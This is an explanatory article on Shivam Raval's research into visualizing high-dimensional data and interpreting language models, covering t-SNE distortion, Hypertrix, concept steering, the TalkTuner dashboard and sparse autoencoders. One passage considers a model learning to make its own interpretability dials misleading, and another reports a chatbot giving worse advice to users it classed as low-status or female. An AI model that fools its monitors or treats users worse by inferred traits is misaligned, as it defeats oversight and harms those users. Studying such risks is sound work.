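# Shivam Raval: work on visualization and the interpretability of language models

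## From a physics doctorate to a visualization lab, 2019 to 2022

Shivam Raval is a machine-learning researcher who works on two connected problems. The first is drawing trustworthy pictures of data with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The second is interpretability, which means trying to explain what happens inside a trained AI model as well as checking its answers. Raval came to both from a doctorate in physics at Harvard University. In *Research Papers*, Raval lists Hypertrix, a method for spotting distortion in such pictures, which won the best short paper award at the IEEE VIS visualization conference in 2024. Raval makes interactive articles that explain interpretability methods to a wider audience.

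The public record of the early years is short. Raval's résumé lists a physics PhD expected in December 2025, with a dissertation on "visualizing and interpreting high-dimensional data: theory and applications". It gives no start year for the degree. Its earliest Harvard date is 2019, for a mentoring and student-leadership role in which Raval advised undergraduates and early graduate students and led outdoor trips. The résumé lists three areas of work under the PhD: the principles of training large general-purpose models, geometric and manifold learning, and human-computer interaction with visualization. It also lists an undated Purcell Fellowship, which Harvard's Department of Physics awards, according to *HONORS & AWARDS*, an earlier recipient's web page.

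The résumé does not mention undergraduate study, any physics research before 2022, or the reason for the change of field. The publications listed on the page *Raval, Shivam* in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, also begin in 2022. By then Raval had joined the group that shaped the rest of the doctorate.

### The Insight + Interaction Lab

Raval became a doctoral researcher in Harvard's Insight + Interaction Lab in February 2022. Harvard SEAS had announced in *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty* that the lab's two leaders would join as professors of computer science, Martin Wattenberg in fall 2021 and Fernanda Viégas in spring 2022.

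Viégas and Wattenberg had worked together since 2003 and came from different fields. Viégas trained in design and took a doctorate at the MIT Media Lab. Wattenberg's doctorate is in mathematics, on dynamical systems, according to a biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. At IBM they led the lab behind Many Eyes, a public platform for making visualizations, and at Google they founded PAIR (People + AI Research), a team that works on AI from the user's side. Their most famous piece is probably the wind map, which shows live surface winds over the United States as moving trails. Harvard SEAS reported that a meteorologist with 25 years in the job told them some differences in wind patterns had become clear only with the map. This is a fair example of what the pair want from visualization in general, which is to help experts notice something new in familiar data.

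At Harvard, Viégas and Wattenberg applied the same ambition to AI models. Their work together "focuses on transparency and interpretability", according to the Kempner Institute's *Fernanda Viégas*, as part of a broader effort to improve how people and AI systems interact. They had already moved in this direction at Google, where they worked with Daniel Smilkov and others to build the Embedding Projector, which Labocine describes as an open-source tool for looking at high-dimensional data in a web browser. A reader needs a little geometry to understand what such a tool shows and where it can mislead.

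### Meaning as geometry

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, image or other item as a point in a space of many dimensions. A model learns to place similar items close together. Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show how they work. Suppose a model gives four short reviews the invented embeddings below.

| Review | Embedding | Place in a flat picture | Praise score |
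|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a soup | (3, 0, 3) | (3, 3) | 3 |
| Complaint about a soup | (1, −4, −1) | (1, −1) | −3 |
| Praise for a train | (−1, 4, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 |
| Complaint about a train | (−3, 0, −3) | (−3, −3) | −3 |

Distance is calculated as in school geometry, by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences, adding the squares and taking the square root. The two soup reviews differ by 2, 4 and 4, so they are 6 apart, as are the two praising reviews. Reviews that differ in both subject and tone are about 8.5 apart.

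Nobody can look at a space of a thousand dimensions, so people make a projection, a two-dimensional picture of the points. The crudest way to make one is to drop some of the numbers. The third column of the table keeps only the first and last of each embedding's three numbers. The soup complaint and the train praise, which have nothing in common, are 8.5 apart in the full space but only 2.8 apart in the picture, where they are the closest pair. A viewer can't tell from the picture alone that this closeness is misleading.

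A better viewpoint would fix this example, because the four points happen to lie on a single flat plane. Real data rarely does, so the popular methods t-SNE and UMAP instead move the points around on the page until each has roughly the neighbors it had in the full space. As a result, large distances and the sizes of clusters may mean very little. In *Writing*, Raval summarizes a 2024 essay in one line, saying that "every 2D embedding of your data is a lie" and that the useful question is which lies are acceptable.

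One defense is to make many pictures and trust only the structures they share. Raval's first paper from the lab, *Identifying Structure in the MIMIC ICU Dataset* (Chin, Raval and colleagues, 2022), applied this approach to a widely used collection of data on 40,000 intensive-care patients. Most earlier analyses had imposed a grouping or an embedding from the top down. The team instead looked for structures that persisted across a range of embedding choices, and two stood out. One sorted patients by the share of oxygen in the gas they breathed, which staff raise when lungs fail. The other sorted them by creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when kidneys fail. A clinician among the five authors confirmed that these were the key features. This checked that the results made medical sense, but it came from inside the team and was a weaker test than finding the same structure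 in another hospital's patients. Zad Chin was first author, Raval was second, and Wattenberg was also an author. The team presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop on health data.

The last column of the table needs one more idea. A concept direction is a line in the space along which one human concept grows stronger or weaker. The simplest way to find one is to average. The two praising reviews average to (1, 2, 2) and the two complaints to (−1, −2, −2), so praise grows along the line from the second point to the first, which is the direction (1, 2, 2). To score a review, multiply its numbers by 1, 2 and 2, add the results, and divide by 3, the length of that arrow:

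score = (1 × first + 2 × second + 2 × third) / 3

The praise for the soup scores (3 + 0 + 6) / 3 = 3. A new review at (2, 1, −1) would score about 0.7, which is lukewarm approval. Changing the subject from train to soup doesn't change the praise score, because the step between them, (4, −4, 2), is perpendicular to the praise direction. In real models the directions are rarely exactly perpendicular, so one concept affects the score for another.

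Raval joked about this picture in the title of a September 2024 talk for an astrophysics audience at Harvard (Wing, 2024, in *AstroAI Lunch Talks*). The title gives one list of numbers for "Monday" and another for "Interpretability", then ends with a question about which direction the talk lies in.

Inside a language model, a text is represented by many points rather than the single finished point described so far. The model passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Each list is also a point in a space, so distances and directions can be used in the same way.

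Researchers usually read a model's activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect one property from them. They collect activations for many texts labeled as praise or complaint, train the probe to find a weight for each number and a cutoff, and then test it on new texts. In the toy example, weights of 1, 2 and 2 with a cutoff of zero sort all four reviews correctly. On a real model, success on new texts shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form. It does not show that the model uses the information, since the property may have no effect on the output. To find out, researchers have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes.

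Physicists learn most of this mathematics early. The score along a concept direction is calculated in the same way as the part of a force that pulls down a slope. Physicists also treat a gas of N particles as one moving point in a space of 6N dimensions, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum, and much of their training concerns which quantities depend on the choice of coordinates. The lab's leaders describe their subject in similar terms. *How Do AI Chatbots See Us?*, the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk by the pair, describes recent interpretability work as "based on high-dimensional geometry". Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) presented the subject at an institute for AI and fundamental physics in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*. This overlap explains why training in physics is useful in the lab's work, but it doesn't explain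 why Raval made the move.

### A dashboard for chatbots

The lab's best-known idea began with a question Viégas asked ChatGPT in 2023. According to Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, Viégas, a native speaker of Portuguese, was testing the chatbot's command of the language and asked what to wear to a formal work event. Portuguese often forces a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a dialogue in which ChatGPT began with masculine forms and switched to feminine ones after the user mentioned a dress. ChatGPT seemed to be inferring the user's gender, which would not have been visible in English.

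Their essay proposes that chatbots should display such guesses on a dashboard beside the conversation. The argument rests on the conjectures that neural networks contain interpretable models of the world they deal with, even where no engineer put them there, and that a simplified reading of those models would help users as a speedometer helps a driver. They think two of these models matter most. The User Model is the network's representation of the person it is talking to, including age, gender, location, and perhaps a judgment of the person's conduct. The System Model is its representation of itself, for instance whether it is currently producing fact or fiction.

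Viégas and Wattenberg cite earlier findings in support of the first conjecture. Researchers had found single neurons in vision networks that respond to curves, lamps or floppy ears, and had used probes to recover grammar from language models. A network that saw only transcripts of the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board. Viégas and Wattenberg co-authored the Othello work and a 2018 paper on a method that finds a concept's direction from a set of examples. They concede that language models could plausibly be a haphazard collection of statistics instead. But they argue that a network may mix a few readable models with many memorized patterns, and that a dashboard needs only the readable part.

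The clothing story does not prove that the system has an inner model of the user. As the two acknowledge, any system able to take in enough of the conversation would make the same switch from the statistics of its training text alone. Only examining the activations could settle the question, and in May 2023 they had not done so. They call the argument "tentative and untested", and report no user studies and no specific evidence of a User Model or System Model in any large system.

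Much of the essay is about what the dials should show. Some accurate readings could do harm. A programmer may not enjoy seeing the system's estimate of their skill, and automatic guesses about gender raise other problems. But a sign that the system is judging the user negatively should be as prominent as a low-fuel light. Viégas and Wattenberg prefer plain gauges to cartoon faces, because a face would imply far more than the data supports. They would also show when the system is confused. The cars drawn on a Tesla's screen sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the software's view of the road is imperfect.

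That autumn, Viégas argued for the chatbot dashboard by comparing it to the controls on everyday machines. People do not understand how cars, washing machines or toasters work, she said, but use them safely because they have dashboards and control panels, according to Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The comparison makes the chatbot dashboard seem somewhat more reliable than it is. A probe for "social class" estimates a disputed category, unlike a fuel gauge, which measures a quantity everyone can define, and the probe's errors may not be obvious to users.

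The essay also discusses the risk that a malicious user might watch the dials to steer a chatbot toward harmful output. Viégas and Wattenberg think the benefits outweigh this risk. A harder case is a system that learns to make its own dials misleading. They suggest further thought about this, and perhaps a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions. That reply is weak, because a norm restrains users but does nothing about a training process that happens to reward activations that look good on the display.

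The proposal acknowledges Raval as one of twelve people who commented on early drafts. Two years later, Viégas and Wattenberg made a stronger case in *Dashboards for AI* (2025). They wrote that many of the representations that probes find are causal, meaning that researchers can use them to change a model's output in predictable ways. They cited a working prototype from their own lab, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), which has twelve authors, including Raval. They also added an argument about regulation, that speed limits depend on speedometers and a society without instruments for AI will struggle to agree on what limits to set.

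## Making maps of high-dimensional data readable, 2023 to 2026

Raval's three first-author papers from these years are about projections of high-dimensional data. An ordinary projection shows clusters, but it doesn't show what they mean or how badly it distorts the data. Raval explained these problems to general readers in an essay, *Seeing Through the Projection* (2024), which begins with a biologist's scatter plot.

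Suppose a researcher measures the activity of 20,000 genes in each of 1,000 cells. t-SNE plots the measurements as six clusters, which the researcher publishes as cell types. Raval says the clusters are real but the distances between them are "largely fictitious". Both t-SNE and UMAP pull neighbors together and push other points apart. When two clusters share no neighbors, the push is almost the only force between them, so the gap in the plot may have almost nothing to do with biology. UMAP preserves somewhat more of the overall layout, though Raval calls the improvement relative.

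The essay includes a demonstration with 50 points in three dimensions, split evenly between two clusters. The reader changes the viewing angle with a slider. The clusters are separate at 0 degrees, seem poorly defined at 40 to 60 degrees, and overlap completely at 90 degrees, although the data never changes. The demonstration exactly models linear methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the flat view in which the points are most spread out. It is only an analogy for t-SNE, which has no viewing angle.

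The 2025 paper *t-SNE exaggerates clusters, provably* proves that nobody can reliably infer from a t-SNE plot how strongly the original data clusters or how extreme its outliers are. With an unsuitable setting, t-SNE can even make random noise look clustered. Six tight groups of points in a plot of cells might therefore come from six cell types or from a much smoother spread of cells.

Raval suggests checking a plot with a Shepard diagram, which plots the original distance between every pair of points (1,225 pairs in the 50-point example) against their distance in the picture. A faithful picture would give a straight line, but real ones give a fan that usually widens at long distances. Raval also asks authors to publish their settings, a measure of distortion and a statement of which claims the plot supports. Raval considers "there are three clusters" probably fine, but almost certainly not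 a claim that one cluster is twice as far away as another.

There is some discouraging evidence on whether advice like this works. For *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers and interviewed 12 researchers who often use such methods and eight specialists who study them. They conclude that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbors, outliers and clusters, but not for comparing distances or densities, though people commonly use them for that too. In 44% of the papers, the choice of method was not explained. Warnings had been in print for years, including a guide to t-SNE that Wattenberg co-wrote, and Jeon and colleagues judge that such efforts have failed because they rarely reach people who aren't already interested. An essay on a personal website has the same problem, so it may be better to put the warning in the picture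 itself.

### What a cluster means

Raval first tried adding explanations to these maps. *Explain-and-Test* (Raval, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for exploring collections of text. In the example, each point is the title of a visualization research paper, and t-SNE determines its position. The user draws a lasso around a group of points and receives two explanations of what the titles have in common.

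One explanation is a cloud of phrases produced with a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest possible gap between two groups. Here the groups are the titles inside the lasso and those outside. For text, the classifier usually learns a weight for each phrase. In an invented example, the weights are +2 for "graph layout", −1.5 for "volume rendering" and 0 for "visualization". A contrastive cloud prints "graph layout" and leaves out "visualization", which is just as common outside the lasso as inside and so doesn't help separate the groups. An ordinary word cloud would probably print "visualization" largest because it appears so often in the selected titles.

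The other explanation is a plain English description from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. It is easier to read than a phrase cloud but harder to check. In *LangLasso*, Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues (2026) later tested the reliability of such descriptions on tables of data rather than texts. They gave a smaller OpenAI model either summary statistics for the lassoed points, a 20% sample of the rows or the complete data. The statistics produced the most accurate descriptions. With the sample, the model used vague phrases like "very common" and once reported a value of −1 where the true average was 0.36. In a test on penguin data, the model failed to report that one cluster contained several species, whichever input it was given. This failure is worrying for any lasso tool because users will often circle groups that have no single theme.

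Raval and colleagues added a way to check the explanation, which they call Assessment by Re-projection. The user types a candidate label, such as "methods for drawing networks", and the system embeds it and adds it to the plot. If the label lands in the lassoed cluster, the researchers count the explanation as validated.

A successful landing shows that the embedding model treats the label as similar to the circled titles, which rules out an explanation that belongs to another part of the map. "Validated" is too strong a word for this, because a vaguer label such as "networks" might land in the same place, so the test doesn't show that the label is the best one. A label may also land there because GPT-4 copied its wording from the titles, since texts with the same words tend to have similar embeddings. The cluster itself may be an accident of the picture. A lasso encloses points that are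 close on the page, and the tool's colors come from clustering the projected positions, so both depend on where t-SNE placed the points. In the earlier example of four reviews, a lasso around the closest pair in the flat picture would have caught the soup complaint and the train praise.

Positioning the label is also technically difficult, because standard t-SNE has no rule for placing a new point on a finished plot, as Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues point out in *FADEx* (2026), which presents a different tool for explaining projections. Any test of this kind therefore needs an extra step to position the label, and an error in that step could move a good label out of its cluster or a bad one in. A stricter test would try several rival labels, some deliberately wrong, and also measure their distances in the full space. Still, the test gives users a way to catch a bad explanation, and Buchmüller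 and colleagues credit the tool with connecting why a cluster forms to whether it holds up.

### How far the picture distorts

Explain-and-Test can't warn users when a group they have circled exists only in the map and not in the underlying data. The next paper, *Hypertrix* (Raval, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024), took up this problem. It won a prize, and Raval presented it at IEEE VIS in October 2024.

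The idea comes from cartography. No flat map of the Earth can keep every shape, area and distance correct. The nineteenth-century mathematician Nicolas Tissot devised a way to show the distortion, which is to draw tiny identical circles all over the globe and see how they appear on the map. On a Mercator map they stay circular but grow toward the poles. At 60 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Oslo, lengths are double what they would be at the equator and areas are four times as large.

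On most maps the circles become ellipses. The long half-axis, a, is the greatest stretch at that spot, and the short half-axis, b, is the least. *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026), a paper about AI models that represent places on Earth, gives the standard measures. The ratio a/b shows how unequal the stretching is, the product ab shows how much areas grow or shrink, and the largest error in any angle is

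ω = 2 arcsin((a − b) / (a + b))

The same calculation works for a projection from three dimensions to two, such as one that sends the point (x, y, z) to (2x, 0.5y). A ball of radius 1 becomes an ellipse with half-axes of 2 and 0.5. The projection stretches one direction four times as much as the other, and angles can be wrong by up to 74 degrees. But the product of the half-axes is 1, so someone who checked only areas would find no distortion.

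The projection drops the third coordinate, so the points (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), on opposite sides of the ball, both land at the center of the ellipse, as would (0, 0, 1000). The ellipse doesn't show this loss. Tissot didn't have this problem because the surface of a globe and a sheet of paper both have two dimensions. In the gene example, any smooth projection must flatten at least 19,998 directions around each point. An indicatrix for high-dimensional data is therefore useful for showing stretch, but unlike Tissot's, it can't show all of the local distortion.

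t-SNE also has no formula like (2x, 0.5y). It produces positions for one particular set of points, and the stretching has to come from an estimate. As Meneses and colleagues describe the Hypertrix procedure, the program lays a regular grid over the finished picture. For each cell it takes the points in and around the cell and fits a linear map, a table of numbers A that converts their high-dimensional positions into their places on the page as closely as possible. For the simple projection above, A would have the rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0).

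The program then multiplies A by its transpose, the same table with rows and columns swapped. The result has two eigenvalues that matter, 4 and 0.25, whose square roots are the half-axes 2 and 0.5. The matching eigenvectors give the directions of the axes, and the program draws the ellipse in the middle of the cell. The color of the ellipse shows the ratio D/d, where D is the average distance between the points in the full space and d is their average distance on the page. Suppose two clusters look equally tight, with d = 2 in both, but D is 10 in one and 4 in the other. The first is two and a half times as spread out in the full space, which a plain t-SNE plot would not show. The ratio is useful mainly for comparing clusters, because the overall scale of a t-SNE plot is arbitrary.

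Raval and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. In a t-SNE plot, each digit forms a cluster. The ellipses showed that the cluster of ones was more compact than the others.

Meneses and colleagues dispute what the ellipses show. They repeated the test on 5,000 of the images, and Hypertrix drew large, stretched ellipses over the handwritten ones. Their own measure, a single number for the greatest stretch around each image, was low in the same place. They attribute the difference to an early step in Hypertrix. When data has more than 50 dimensions, the program first compresses it with PCA and measures distortion from the compressed version, which may already have squeezed the ones together. This is plausible, but they assumed it without testing it. Another explanation is that most handwritten ones are a single stroke and resemble each other more than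 other digits do, so t-SNE has to stretch them to make a cluster of ordinary size. In that case the large ellipses are correct. Comparing the average distance between ones with the average for other digits, using the raw pixels, would largely settle the question.

A more serious objection from Meneses and colleagues is that Hypertrix chooses each cell's neighbors from the picture, not from the original data. The ellipses are meant to show where the picture is untrustworthy, but in the worst of those places unrelated points may sit side by side and spoil the estimate. Meneses and colleagues also found that the paper's formula for the half-axes is the inverse of the one in its code. In the worked example, the printed formula would give 0.5 and 2 and turn the ellipse on its side. They treat this as a typing error, since the code makes sense.

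Their alternative takes neighbors from the original data and fits one map per point. But in the worked example, a single number for greatest stretch would be 2, which wouldn't show the squeeze in the other direction. Meneses and colleagues acknowledge that shapes like those of Hypertrix can carry more information in one mark, but that readers have to learn what the shapes mean. Other researchers draw similar ellipses. *Comparing t-SNE Hyperparameters in the Hydra Atlas*, a tutorial for the software package distortions, puts them on plots of cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal. It also draws lines between cells that are neighbors in the data but far apart on the page. The lines seem a valuable addition, because an ellipse describes stretching in one place and can't show that the plot has split a group in two.

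### Redrawing the map around a concept

Both tools use a fixed layout for the picture. *Latent manipulator* (Raval, Dunnell and Lippman, 2026), a six-page paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, describes a way for users to change it. Kevin Dunnell and Andrew Lippman had worked on a similar problem at the MIT Media Lab, where they helped build a map of the lab's research projects for people who want to browse rather than search. *Latent Lab* (Dunnell, Painter and colleagues, 2023) presents that map. The current version, on the lab's *Latent Lab* site, lets users steer the view by typing a phrase.

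One reader may want to group a collection of research papers by topic and another by research method. The papers' embeddings usually reflect one grouping more than the other. Switching from t-SNE to UMAP or adjusting the settings changes little, because every version starts from the same embeddings. Raval, Dunnell and Lippman change the embeddings before making the map.

The user supplies contrasting examples of a concept, and the system calculates a concept direction from them. Averaging would be enough, as in the earlier example of praise and complaint. For example, four invented papers might have embeddings with only two numbers, the first for topic and the second for method.

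| Paper | Original | Method amplified | Method suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews about health | (3, 1) | (3, 5) | (3, 0) |
| Experiment about health | (3, −1) | (3, −5) | (3, 0) |
| Interviews about games | (−3, 1) | (−3, 5) | (−3, 0) |
| Experiment about games | (−3, −1) | (−3, −5) | (−3, 0) |

The two interview papers average to (0, 1) and the two experiments to (0, −1). The difference is (0, 2), which shrinks to (0, 1) at length 1. To amplify the concept, the system can multiply each paper's score along that direction by some factor k and leave everything else alone:

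new point = old point + (k − 1) × score × direction

For the point (3, 1) the score is 1. With k = 5 the point moves to (3, 5), and with k = 0 it moves to (3, 0). In the original data the health interviews are 2 away from the health experiment and 6 away from the games interviews, so a map would group them by topic. After amplification with k = 5, the distances are 10 and 6, so a map would group them by method. Suppression with k = 0 removes the difference in method. No model needs retraining, and the arithmetic is quick even for a large collection.

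The result depends heavily on which examples the user chooses. If a careless user contrasts only the health interviews with the games experiment, the difference becomes (6, 2), three parts topic to one part method. Amplifying it would mostly push the two topics further apart. The user would see a sharper map and might attribute the change to the wrong concept.

In one of the paper's two case studies, on a collection of CHI papers, steering brought out similarities of method across different research areas. In the other, on literary text, it revealed narrative patterns that were faint in the default view. The abstract reports no user tests, and the case studies are weak evidence for a tool that is supposed to serve other people's goals. A large enough steering strength k will also turn almost any direction, even a random one, into the main division on the map. A new pattern is more convincing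 if it appears at a modest k, or if random directions of the same strength don't produce a similar one.

Several researchers were working on the same problem in 2026. Liu, Krokos and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Semantic Steering of Text Embedding Projection Spaces*, also start from examples that the user has grouped, but use a language model to extend the grouping to the rest of the collection item by item. This takes more computation with every added document, but the language model can apply knowledge that the embeddings lack, whereas multiplying a score can only bring out differences that the embeddings already contain. A Virginia Tech dissertation, *Explaining and Steering Embedding Projections for Visual Analytics* (2026), treats explanation and steering as one problem, on the grounds that people can see where documents sit on a map without knowing why they are there or how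 to rearrange them.

### Uses in science

According to Raval's résumé, collaborators have used the embedding tools to find "new insights" in intensive care, interpretability and physics. The résumé doesn't name the collaborators or describe the insights. The 2022 intensive-care study could be one example.

The best-documented link to physics is *Augmenting X-Ray Astronomical Representations with Scientific Knowledge Through Contrastive Learning* (Martínez-Galarza, Vago and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on which Raval is the third of twelve authors. Connecting data to its meaning is harder here than in Explain-and-Test, where labels and documents are both text and one model can embed them in the same space. An X-ray telescope records the arrival of individual photons, which no text model can read directly. Martínez-Galarza, Vago and colleagues therefore built separate embeddings for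 the X-ray data and the text, and trained a system to align them.

The team modeled the X-ray data with a Poisson process autodecoder, which learns a short list of numbers for each object from which it can reconstruct the observations. A Poisson process is the standard model for events that arrive at random, like photons. A language model wrote summaries of each object's physical properties, and the team embedded those summaries. They then used contrastive learning to move each object toward its own summary and away from the summaries of other objects. They tested the combined embeddings on predicting numerical properties and showed how an astronomer might use them to interpret a newly observed source.

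Some of the same researchers, without Raval, later measured how well such matching works in *Augmenting representations with scientific papers* (Pinciroli Vago, Di Tella and colleagues, 2026). They started from X-ray spectra, which record how much energy a source emits at each wavelength, and searched for the matching text. For 20% of the spectra, the right text was among the top 1% of candidates. The rate expected from guessing is 1%, so the alignment is real, but an astronomer who relied on that shortlist would still miss the right text for most spectra. Combining the shared embeddings with the separate ones gave the best results, which suggests that aligning the two kinds of data loses some of the information in each.

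## Looking inside language models, 2024 to 2025

Raval's lab showed that a concept direction, which can rearrange a map of research papers, can change the advice a chatbot gives. It did this with TalkTuner, a working version of the dashboard that Viégas and Wattenberg had proposed in 2023. TalkTuner also lets users change the chatbot's guesses about them. Yida Chen was first author of the paper, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, and Raval was ninth of twelve.

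### Reading a chatbot's guesses

The team used LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot from Meta that anyone can download and inspect. To train linear probes, they needed conversations labeled with facts about the user, which were not readily available. So they had GPT-3.5 and the Meta model write 13,900 conversations, each with an imagined user of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the Meta model's activations at the last word. They trained each probe to distinguish one category, such as older adults, from the others.

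The best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time on conversations held back from training. This was a fairly easy test, because the team had told the models to write conversations that reflected the user's attributes. The team also dropped a non-binary gender category after finding that the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

To change the model's guess about a user, the system adds a probe's direction, multiplied by 8, to the activations in ten of the model's layers. The team tested this with 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, steered toward contrasting kinds of user. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the kinds of user on 93 to 100% of the questions, compared with 50% for random guessing.

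Those results came from a second set of probes, which the team trained on activations from the end of the user's last message. The original probes were slightly better at reading attributes but worse at changing the answers, succeeding 80 to 93% of the time. The best direction for detecting a property is therefore not always the best one for controlling it. Both sets changed the answers, which provided the evidence that the 2023 proposal lacked.

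Some effects were worse than a change of tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

In TalkTuner, each guess about the user appears beside the conversation, with the system's confidence as a percentage. The user can pin a category at 100% or 0% and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, though some of that gap could be chance, since there were only eight men and eleven women.

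Nearly half of the participants found biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got eight days after setting socioeconomic status to low. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her profile. The chatbot misclassified one man as a woman and offered him dresses. The dashboard accurately showed how the chatbot had classified him, which matters more for explaining an answer than whether the classification is correct.

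The nineteen participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's guesses, rating this 6.11 out of 7 on average. But five found it uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Sixteen were students or researchers, so the ratings are weak evidence of how the wider public would react.

In Harvard's later account of the project, Weaver lists race among the assumptions the dashboard shows, but it was not one of the four attributes in the 2024 prototype, although some participants had asked for ethnicity. The account also raises the question of whether AI developers should have to be more transparent. Wattenberg says people don't expect another human to be a blank slate and should treat AI the same way, as "something that has a point of view".

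### Lumiscope and the case for explorables

In the September 2024 AstroAI talk, Raval cited the dashboard as one use of the idea that language models represent many human concepts as directions in activation space. Recent findings suggest this, according to the abstract that Wing posted. One paper cited in the abstract found that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. Raval compared a model's activations to a brain scan and asked how to break the scan down into its "most atomic units".

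A probe can only test for a concept that a researcher has already chosen, while a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidate concepts. Raval used toy examples and synthetic data to show the benefits and difficulties of sparse autoencoders. The researcher knows which concepts went into such data, so they can check whether the method finds them.

The talk ended with Lumiscope, a platform in development that would let researchers study leading models interactively without programming each technique themselves. Raval's case study used Patchscopes, which Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues compare to surgery in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (2024). A researcher takes an activation from one place in a model and puts it in another, which requires no training. For example, the activation for a person's name could go into a prompt that asks for a description,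 and the model's answer would show what the activation contains. Raval reported early findings on extracting facts about people and things, and on measuring bias.

Lumiscope seems never to have been released publicly. It isn't in Raval's résumé or list of papers, and there is no sign of it elsewhere. In an interview for Davis (2025), in *Visualizing Interpretability*, Raval said interactive pictures help researchers form and check hypotheses, but worried that researchers might be reluctant to try new tools.

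Raval has had more success with explorables, online articles whose figures the reader can manipulate. Raval calls static figures "a compromise forced by print" in the description of an August 2024 essay, *The Case for Explorable Explanations*. The name and much of the idea come from Victor's *Explorable Explanations* (2011). Victor wanted to help active readers, who ask questions, consider alternatives and even doubt the author, because an ordinary page shows them only the author's argument. Raval has the more practical aim of reaching developers and policymakers as well as researchers. A longer essay on Raval's site, *The Future of Interactive Academic Papers [Claude generated fluff]* (2024), doesn't show Raval's reasons, since according to its title the text was generated by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

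The argument works well for the rotating clusters in *Seeing Through the Projection*, where readers learn more from moving one slider than from any single picture. But whoever builds an explorable still decides what the sliders control, so a reader can explore freely and never see the case where the method fails.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Raval has been an external collaborator with Google's PAIR team since August 2024, according to his résumé. The public result is *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an interactive article by eight authors. It begins by explaining why a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes, are hard to read directly. One number may respond to many unrelated concepts, probably because a model needs to represent more concepts than it has numbers. Researchers call this explanation the superposition hypothesis.

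A small invented model shows how that is possible. Each of its activations has only two numbers, but it represents three concepts by spacing their directions evenly around a circle. The direction for cats is (1, 0), for law (−0.5, 0.87) and for computer code (−0.5, −0.87).

| Text | Activation | Features (cats, law, code) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| About cats | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
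| About law | (−1, 1.73) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) |
| About cats and law | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activation into a longer list of features. In this example, it scores the activation along each direction, as in the earlier calculation for praise, and replaces negative scores with zero. The text about cats scores 2 for cats and −1 for each of the other two directions, so its features are (2, 0, 0). The decoder then multiplies each direction by its feature and adds the results to rebuild the activation.

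This simple encoder recovers the first two rows perfectly. In the third, two concepts are active at once and partly cancel, so it recovers only half of each. Packing many concepts into a few numbers works best when few of the concepts are active at a time.

A real autoencoder doesn't know the directions in advance. It starts with arbitrary ones and adjusts them over millions of activations to make this total as small as possible:

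loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the features

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is lower when the copy of the activation is more accurate. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss when features are active. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is very small, the autoencoder can copy activations using many features that mean nothing to a person, and if λ is very large, it leaves out real information.

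Training produces features without names. To label one, researchers collect texts that activate it and ask a language model what they have in common. This is quick enough for thousands of features, but a label based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly can miss what the feature does in other texts.

With labels, a user can steer the model. In the toy example, raising the cats feature from 0 to 2 in the text about law changes the features to (2, 2, 0). The decoder turns these into (1, 1.73), the activation for a text about both subjects. The system replaces the original activation with this one, and the model continues from there. The replacement also carries any reconstruction error, so an odd answer might come from that error rather than from the steering. For this reason, the steered answer should be compared with the answer the model gives from a reconstruction with no features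 changed.

The explorable's largest figure is a UMAP map of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Readers can search it or hover over a point to see its label. Many of the features concern programming, which Hussein and colleagues think probably reflects the training data. As in other UMAP maps, the gaps between clusters may not be meaningful. Gemma Scope's designers chose the number of features, so it is not a count of the concepts in the model.

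The article ends with a live demonstration in which readers can steer Gemma with features and strengths they choose. This partly addresses the worry about sliders that show only what the author selected. But the article contains little about how the method fails, beyond a remark that much about it remains unknown.

### Shrinkage and splitting

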